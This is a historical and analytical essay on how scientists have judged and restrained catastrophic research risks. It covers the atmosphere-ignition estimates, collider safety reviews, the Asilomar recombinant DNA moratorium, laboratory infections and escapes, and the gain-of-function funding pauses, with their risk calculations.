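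In 1976, Bethe rejected Buck's account of her interview with Compton. He wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. But Compton lived for three years after the interview and apparently never disputed Buck's account.

Bethe had also been less categorical in earlier years, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He may have exaggerated this to make the hydrogen bomb look safe.

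Bethe and Compton may have been answering different questions. Bethe was right that the air either could burn or could not, but there was still some probability that the physicists had made a mistake. Ord gives the example of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. The explosion was three times as large as the 5 megatons that scientists at Los Alamos expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

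Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake in the ignition calculation, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the air would ignite if there was one. The overall risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit, even if the calculation gave a risk of zero. This is why the credibility of a very small risk estimate depends on how well the calculation has been checked.

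That checking was limited. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently, while another group looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed. Both would have been possible without breaking secrecy.

Compton's limit is also less strict than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945:

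0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

This counts only people alive at the time. If extinction would also have prevented 10 trillion future lives, a number at the low end of the estimates AI Impacts cites, the expected loss rises to 30 million lives.

Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this ruled out accepting any risk of igniting the atmosphere. He may instead have meant that beating Germany justified a tiny risk, but that reason no longer applied by the first test on 16 July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, although the war with Japan continued.

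German physicists had not ruled out a similar disaster either. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control. If the Americans had stopped their work, the Germans might therefore still have caused such a disaster. But a burning atmosphere would have killed both sides, so in principle each had a reason to share its calculations of that risk with the other, though not its work on the bomb itself.

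### The collider reviews of 1999

Physicists faced a similar question before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. After news reports suggested that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. This was the case that Parson tentatively counted as a success.

The committee concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. It found strong theoretical reasons to think the collider was safe, and noted that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival, it calculated an upper limit on the risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on its assumptions. (AI Impacts misprints the first figure, 10⁻⁵, as one in ten thousand.) A second group, whose report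 CERN published, used the frequency of exploding stars to calculate an upper limit of 2 in 100 million, which it called "safe and stringent".

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that neither group had weighed these ceilings against the number of people at risk. With about 6 billion people alive, the second group's ceiling allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Using established safety standards for radiation, he proposed limiting the risk to one in a quadrillion a year, or far less if future generations count.

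| Figure | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among people then alive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compton's limit | 3 in 1 million | 6,900 |
| Brookhaven committee's highest ceiling | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Second group's ceiling | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven committee's lowest ceiling | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Kent's limit | 1 in 1 quadrillion a year | 0.000006 a year |

The collider figures are upper limits on the risk, so the real risk may have been far lower or zero. This is a fair defence of the Brookhaven committee, which relied mainly on theory, but it does not help the second group much, because they had called the upper limit itself safe. The committee seems to have noticed the problem. In its first draft it described its limits as a comfortable margin, but in the final version it said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

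Kent's limit may be impossible to apply, because no committee could be sure that the chance of an overlooked mistake in its reasoning was below one in a quadrillion. Applied strictly, the limit would forbid almost any experiment that someone could imagine ending the world.

His advice on procedure is more useful. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and people to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance. Otherwise they can choose a limit that their own project meets. By Buck's account, the calculated risk of Compton's project was slightly below his limit of three in a million, and nobody recorded whether he chose that limit before or after he saw the result. But a numerical limit is only useful when scientists can calculate the risk, and the biologists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could not.

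## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months in 1974 and 1975, before the work had hurt anyone, and then resumed them under strict rules. This shows that a whole field can pause experiments on suspicion alone, at least briefly. It is harder to say whether the pause was worth it, because the organisms biologists feared never appeared.

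### Berg's experiment and Pollack's objection

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry new genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish behave like cancer cells. By 1971 Berg's group also planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). They would use K-12, a strain kept in laboratories since the 1920s, but other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

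In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack warned him against putting the genes of a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. His group joined the two kinds of DNA in 1972 but did not put the combined DNA into bacteria.

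The evidence on SV40 was partly reassuring. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey cells, and some batches contained the virus. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, experts found no sign that cancer had become more common among the several million people who had received those batches. But none of those people had carried a gut bacterium that might keep copying the virus's genes.

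At the same meeting, one scientist suggested that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, disagreed because the people who died might have no connection to the research.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg could cancel his own experiment, but other scientists soon had an easier way to do similar ones. In 1972 researchers found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky ends" on the DNA it cuts, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, used it to join two *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Each plasmid carried a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* took up the combined plasmid.

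Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Two worried participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to add a discussion of the hazards. In about half an hour on the last morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their request.

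The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, which met in April 1974. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. He was shocked. In July the committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

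- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, if those bacteria did not already have it. This included combining resistance to several useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to plasmids, although many animal cells contain DNA resembling that of tumour viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, it called for an international meeting in early 1975.

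Neither Cohen nor any other expert on plasmids had attended the April meeting. He worried that the committee would single out his field, and he threatened to write a separate letter. Berg instead invited him and Boyer, the people best placed to do the experiments, to sign the committee's call to stop them, and both did.

As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied with the moratorium (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*), but nobody was inspecting laboratories. Biologists did not always keep such promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, would share some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and some of them broke it.

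Berg had several advantages over Leó Szilárd, whose appeal to Joliot failed in 1939. The Academy backed Berg, the field was small, the halt covered only some experiments, and scientists could expect a decision within months. They also did not fear that an enemy would use the time to build a weapon.

### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose the scientists, most of whom were molecular biologists. A few lawyers also attended, along with 16 journalists, who agreed not to publish until the meeting ended.

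Few of the scientists at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. When one working group proposed detailed restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled germs that could cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience. When Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, then proposed ending it without the group's restrictions, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

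Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had won a Nobel Prize, feared that the recommendations would become law. Others thought the precautions were too weak. Lewis dissented from the animal virus group's first report because he wanted scientists to wait for carriers that could not spread outside the laboratory. A day later the group issued a new report closer to his position, and all eight signatories supported it.

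On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and that people harmed by an experiment might sue. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might get authority over their research. This frightened many of the scientists and made them more determined to agree on their own rules. The organisers worked through the night on a draft statement.

The next morning, Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for one on this sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Just after the lunch bell, Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

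The near-unanimous vote may overstate how much the scientists agreed. Anderson later said that he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider everything. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) also reports a claim, based on accounts by Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they wished.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had reduced a wider ethical question to a technical problem. Inf'OGM (2025) quotes a similar complaint from 1975 by Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, later said that the meeting succeeded largely because they kept it to scientific questions. They may well be right, since 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering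 human beings in four days. But because the meeting left such questions out, it is poor evidence that scientists can agree on how others should use a technology.

### How the rules matched containment to risk

The main rule in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The statement described four levels of containment.

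| Estimated risk | Main laboratory precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, limited access, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Ones that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
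| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in a laboratory |

The last column describes biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting. Scientists would supplement walls and filters by breeding bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. For example, a strain might need a nutrient that is scarce in nature, or die in sunlight.

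The risk levels were educated guesses. DNA from warm-blooded animals ranked as riskier than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The next table shows how the recommendations changed between the letter and the conference.

| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer | Defer |
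| Giving disease germs resistance to a useful antibiotic | Defer | Moderate or high containment |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Usually moderate containment and weakened bacteria |
| Joining DNA from mammals to plasmids | Consider carefully | Moderate containment and weakened bacteria |
| Joining DNA from frogs to plasmids | Consider carefully | Low containment and the safest bacteria available |
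| Using DNA from highly dangerous germs | Not listed separately | Defer |

The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium but made some research harder. Before the meeting, scientists could put mouse DNA into ordinary E. coli K-12 after careful thought. Afterwards, they needed a more secure laboratory and a weakened strain that nobody had finished developing.

An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976, NIH released full guidelines for its own laboratories and those it funded. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (NIH, 1976). The guidelines also banned releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

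The guidelines rated the laboratory for each permitted experiment from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves). They rated the bacteria and the carrier from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with approved carriers. In an EK2 system, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted genes outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals.

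Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each kind of containment was a backup for the other. A millilitre of dense culture can hold about a billion bacteria, so even an EK2 system might leave around ten survivors after a small spill.

### Cambridge and Congress

Scientists at Asilomar had hoped that regulating themselves would prevent legislation, but the debate soon became public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that none of them had known anything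 about recombinant DNA.

The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month. The outcome could reassure scientists who feared an ignorant public, because laypeople had studied the question and reached almost the same answer as NIH. But the board started from the NIH guidelines, so its decision doesn't show that laypeople could have written them.

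In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of them meant to extend the guidelines to private companies. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Berg thought that politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology might make money. Companies generally followed the guidelines anyway. According to Grace, they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they could afford the precautions and had a lot to lose from an accident.

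### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Some of the evidence was older than the guidelines. Anderson and William Smith, another British scientist, had already told the Asilomar meeting about experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate had moved too fast for most participants to take this in.

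NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, after public hearings and 170 written responses. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them. The Asilomar scientists had expected this, since they wanted high standards at first and revisions as knowledge improved.

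Grist gives a less flattering account of the safety tests, drawing on work by the historian Susan Wright. When scientists met to plan the tests, some argued against using known disease germs because an alarming result would be bad for the field. One called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". They chose weakened bacteria instead, but some test animals still developed tumours. In 1979 NIH nevertheless told reporters that this kind of research was perfectly safe.

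This is a serious criticism of how NIH presented the evidence, because tests on weakened bacteria could show whether typical experiments were safe but not what would happen if someone added the same genes to a dangerous germ.

Later experience is better evidence. By 1983, Talbot reports, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm. If there were three million clones and all were alike, a standard statistical rule would put the risk of harm from each one below about one in a million. But the clones were not all alike, and ten years was too short to rule out a slow-developing cancer, though scientists have since had several more decades to notice one.

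### Was the danger real, and was the decision sound?

Grace judges Asilomar by several tests, including whether the danger was real. She finds wide agreement that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. An accidental release of something dangerous is possible but very unlikely. The moratorium therefore counts as a false alarm, and it is a better-supported example than the ban on dumping sewage sludge that the European Environment Agency discussed.

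A precaution can be reasonable even if the feared harm never occurs. If scientists had correctly put the chance of a serious outbreak at 1 in 100, there would have been no such outbreak 99 times out of 100. Fredrickson argues that people judging the conference should ignore both the later absence of harm and the enormous later benefits, because those voting in 1975 knew of neither. He had a stake in the matter because he ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, but his argument is sound.

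The absence of accidents under the strict rules proves neither side right, because supporters can say that containment prevented them and critics can say that there was nothing to prevent. The record after 1978 is better evidence, since scientists did far more experiments with fewer precautions and still caused no known harm. Grace also reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed, so they contributed less to the early safety record than it seemed at the time. Both facts support the critics' view that the danger was small, but they do not show that anyone could have known this in 1974.

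Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that the risks were low. Berg thought they had overestimated the risks, but that prudence was sensible because they had no data. AI Impacts also quotes him as saying in 2015 that the committee privately thought there was probably little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". This is a weak justification by itself, because nobody can rule out all risk in any experiment. A better one is that the experiments could have produced an organism that spread by itself, and that briefly delaying a few of them would do little harm.

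Even a rough calculation shows how much depends on the probability. Suppose that an outbreak would have killed a million people and that the precautions would have prevented half of such outbreaks:

expected deaths prevented = chance of outbreak × 1,000,000 × 0.5

In 1974 nobody could say whether the chance of disaster was closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million. At 1 in 1,000, the precautions would have saved 500 lives on average, which would easily justify a few months' delay, but at 1 in 100 million they would have saved only 0.005.

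Biologists learned little about the hazards during the moratorium, which made it less useful than it could have been. They used the time mainly to organise a meeting and think of better containment. The evidence that settled most of the argument about K-12 came together in 1977, and NIH did not publish a plan for assessing the risks until 1979. If NIH had funded thorough tests as soon as Berg's committee asked for them in 1974, it might have been able to relax the rules sooner.

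### Would the precautions have worked?

Grace thinks that the containment would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, though how much depends on what escaped. Suppose that an organism gets out of a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

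In that case, an indefinite ban might have been the only adequate response, and the scientists at Asilomar probably would not have agreed to one. They wanted to continue their work and keep control of it, and some opposed any restriction on science on principle. They also tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiment had been his. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists will accept a short pause and burdensome precautions, but not that they would give up a field.

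### What it cost and what it left behind

The moratorium lasted about seven months, but the delay was longer for some research. Many experiments with animal viruses needed weakened bacteria, and NIH certified the first suitable strain only after the guidelines came out in June 1976. American scientists probably waited at least two years to do these experiments. Most of the rules stayed strict until the end of 1978, and researchers had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories.

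Nobody seems to have calculated the total harm from the restrictions. They cannot have held research back severely, because by 1983 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. A delay to bacterial insulin would also have caused fewer deaths than one might expect, because people with diabetes could already use insulin from pigs and cattle. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells insulin users to be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. That makes sense if the conference prevented a harsher law, but nobody can know whether Congress would have passed one.

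Baltimore thought that worry about engineered germs had drawn attention away from natural ones, which he considered more effective as weapons.

The clearest lasting benefit was better laboratory safety. Before Asilomar, many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. The new rules made them learn safer habits, which would have been useful even if recombinant DNA had posed no danger. Universities also set up biosafety committees, and from 1978 each committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

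Berg believed that the scientists' openness won them public trust. *Taking responsibility*, an article written for the fiftieth anniversary, argues instead that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but caused distrust later. Both could be true, since people may admire researchers for warning of a danger and still resent having no part in the decision.

### The fiftieth-anniversary meeting

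About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers invited social scientists, artists and campaigners as well as biologists, and included 50 younger "Next Generation Leaders". They also took up subjects that the original organisers had avoided. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the programme covered biological weapons, research on pathogens, artificial intelligence and the use of engineered organisms outside laboratories. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

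The 1975 meeting had ended with one statement. This time participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One of the younger participants was dissatisfied even with the wider guest list, writing in an account published by GMWatch that most of those present still worked in biotechnology.

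One person interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) had come to believe that researchers should not be the only people with a say. He thought the stakes were much higher than in 1975, but found it hard to imagine another meeting like Asilomar, because the tools for altering genes had become cheap and widely available. In 1975, Berg could gather scientists from most of the leading laboratories in one conference centre.

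## Laboratory accidents and the limits placed on pathogen research

The biologists at Asilomar were arguing about organisms that nobody had ever seen. Researchers who work with smallpox, anthrax or influenza already know that their germs kill people, so their record tests whether containment and restraint hold when the danger is known. Containment has made laboratories much safer, but germs still escape. Restraint has mostly meant pauses in research, and scientists still disagree about which experiments should stop for good.

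### Infections among laboratory workers

Around 1950 the American microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike began surveying laboratories about infections among their staff. The surveys eventually recorded 4,079 infections and 168 deaths for the years 1930 to 1978. Fewer than a fifth of the infections followed a noticed accident. Most of the other infected workers had probably breathed in droplets too fine to see, which ordinary bench work can produce.

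Engineers therefore concentrated on controlling the air. An ordinary safety cabinet has an open front and draws air away from the worker through a filter. Laboratories now follow four biosafety levels, much like the P1 to P4 levels that NIH set for recombinant DNA. Level 3 laboratories rely mainly on open-front cabinets, and level 4 laboratories on airtight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

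A later literature search, covering roughly the twenty years after 1978, found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. The yearly average had fallen from about 83 infections to 63, although there were many more laboratories. Both counts omit unreported cases, and better drugs probably explain some of the fall in deaths, so the figures cannot show exactly how much the cabinets helped.

Recent American figures are more encouraging. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli, Fumanelli and colleagues, 2013) states that laboratories handling the most tightly regulated germs and toxins filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else.

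Other countries had worse accidents in the same decade. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented human exposures to high-consequence germs between 1975 and 2016. These include three outbreaks of SARS, a dangerous lung disease, that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing, researchers handled virus they wrongly believed they had killed. A better safety cabinet would not have helped, because they thought they no longer needed one. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

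### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory run by the virologist Henry Bedson. She fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case, in Somalia, and died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Bedson killed himself while Parker was still in hospital.

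An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. A court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law after experts disputed that explanation. Nobody has established how Parker caught the disease.

The medical school had had an earlier warning in 1966, when another photographer there caught a mild form of smallpox and passed it on. By 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted as few laboratories as possible to keep the virus, and Bedson was due to stop at the end of the year. This safety measure may have made his laboratory more dangerous in its last months, because he had stepped up his research to finish in time.

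Health officials traced, vaccinated and isolated Parker's contacts, and her mother was the last case. WHO then persuaded other laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two, in the United States and the Soviet Union, officially held any. This is one of the clearest examples of lasting restraint in research, but it was unusually easy to accept because smallpox no longer infected anyone and few scientists needed the virus. Even so, in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox virus that had been forgotten for decades.

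### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released a plume of anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. A former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it, but he had heard this second-hand.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They vaccinated tens of thousands of residents. The security service took away the hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

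The plant was part of a programme that the Soviet Union had promised to give up when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The treaty had no inspectors. Secrecy also harmed the patients, because doctors who did not know about the plume could not tell who had been exposed or how long to treat them.

### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mainly affected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to almost the same virus in the 1950s and were largely immune. That virus had stopped circulating in 1957. Influenza viruses normally change a great deal in twenty years, but the 1977 strain had hardly changed since about 1950, so it had almost certainly been stored in a freezer.

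Scientists disagree about how the virus got out. Some suspect a laboratory accident. Others think it came from a trial in which researchers either gave people a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough or deliberately infected volunteers to test a vaccine. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, points out that researchers of the time tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people and used little containment. He concludes that the episode cannot show that a virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory. He is right, but if the vaccine explanation is correct, research still caused a pandemic, and stronger containment would not have prevented it.

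One common estimate is that the 1977 influenza killed 700,000 people, though nobody counted the deaths reliably. Officials could only add the strain to vaccines, and its descendants circulated until 2009. The death tolls of the three events differed mainly because of how the germs spread. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and smallpox spreads slowly enough for vaccination to stop it, but nobody has ever stopped a new influenza once it had spread widely.

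Some people suspect that Covid-19 also began with research, when the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, possibly after scientists had altered it. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals that passed the virus to people.

### Two pauses in gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that might make a dangerous germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams, one led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. The teams hoped to learn which genetic changes officials should watch for when monitoring wild viruses.

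American government advisers asked the teams to withhold details that might help someone make a weapon. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted about a year, since Yandell (2013), in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that researchers had ended it in January 2013, although *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* gives its length as more than eight months. The pause held back only new experiments, and while it was in force both teams published the results that had caused the alarm in full, after the advisers changed their minds.

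The researchers continued working in the field. Soon afterwards, 22 virologists announced their interest in similar work on another bird flu, H7N9 (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*).

The government imposed the second pause. During 2014 American officials discovered the forgotten smallpox vials, and staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mishandled anthrax and accidentally sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or the related disease MERS more harmful or easier to spread in mammals. The halt did not cover disease surveillance or vaccine development. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the halt and reported that 18 NIH projects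 might fall under it.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017. The government used the time better than biologists had used the 1974 moratorium, because NIH paid Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. The 2017 framework then let funding resume if a health department panel first reviewed any project likely to create or use an enhanced germ that could cause a pandemic. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because the funding agencies decided which projects to send it.

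### The risk per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby, both specialists in public health, wanted numbers in place of general arguments. They multiplied four quantities to estimate the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on a deadly influenza virus that spreads easily:

chance that a worker catches it × chance that it then spreads widely × number of people infected × share of them who die

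One estimate of the pandemic risk from laboratory accidents took its infection rate from American reports for 2004 to 2010, which recorded 4 infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In computer models, the chance that such an infection would spread widely was between 5 and 60 per cent. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's people, and the population at the time of the estimate was about 7 billion. The estimate assumed that between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected would die.

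- Low estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 × (0.24 × 7 billion) × 0.01 = about 1,700 deaths
- High estimate: 0.002 × 0.6 × (0.38 × 7 billion) × 0.6 = about 1.9 million deaths

The published range is 2,000 to 1.4 million, and most of the difference comes from rounding. (The paper also gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but its own figures imply about 17 million.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the estimate might be too high, because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimate might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

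Fouchier replied with figures for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the American infections involved a virus, so he began with a risk of less than 1 in 70,000 for each worker each year. He then reduced it for each precaution:

1. Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs make infection at least ten times less likely. He called this an assumption, because nobody had measured it.
2. Vaccination prevents 65 per cent of the remaining infections.
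3. Antiviral drugs, given straight after any exposure, prevent 80 per cent of the rest.

This left about 1 chance in 10 million per worker. He also lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread, by a factor of 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another factor of 100 because they would go into quarantine, and by a factor of 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

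| Estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for a laboratory with ten workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an infection each year | 0.2 per cent | less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5 to 60 per cent | 0.00025 to 0.003 per cent |
| Chance of both in one year | 0.01 to 0.12 per cent | at most 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that seeing no infections does not show that the risk is zero. By a standard statistical rule, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a risk of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is close to their original figure. Workers had also caught infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Fouchier's starting figure counted everyone permitted to handle dangerous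 germs, about 10,000 people a year, regardless of how much time each spent in the laboratory. NIH's infectious disease institute had recorded hours instead, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated a risk of about 1 per cent for each full-time year worked there.

Fouchier's precautions surely reduce the risk, and it was reasonable to ask critics to count them. But he multiplied the reductions as if each worked independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure, and in the old surveys most infected workers had not noticed any exposure. If only one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the spread about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. His estimate of once in 33 billion years also leaves out the chance that a step in the reasoning is wrong, as do the calculations about igniting the atmosphere.

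Gryphon Scientific's estimate is nearer to the critics' than to Fouchier's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this research in the United States at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, both on the firm's staff, called for much more research on how laboratory accidents happen.

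About 14 laboratories worldwide were doing this kind of work on bird flu in 2017. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would give them a combined risk of causing a pandemic of 0.14 to 1.7 per cent a year. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years, or 3 per cent a year. Fouchier is therefore right that nature is the more likely source of the next pandemic, but at the high end of the range these laboratories would raise the annual risk by about half.

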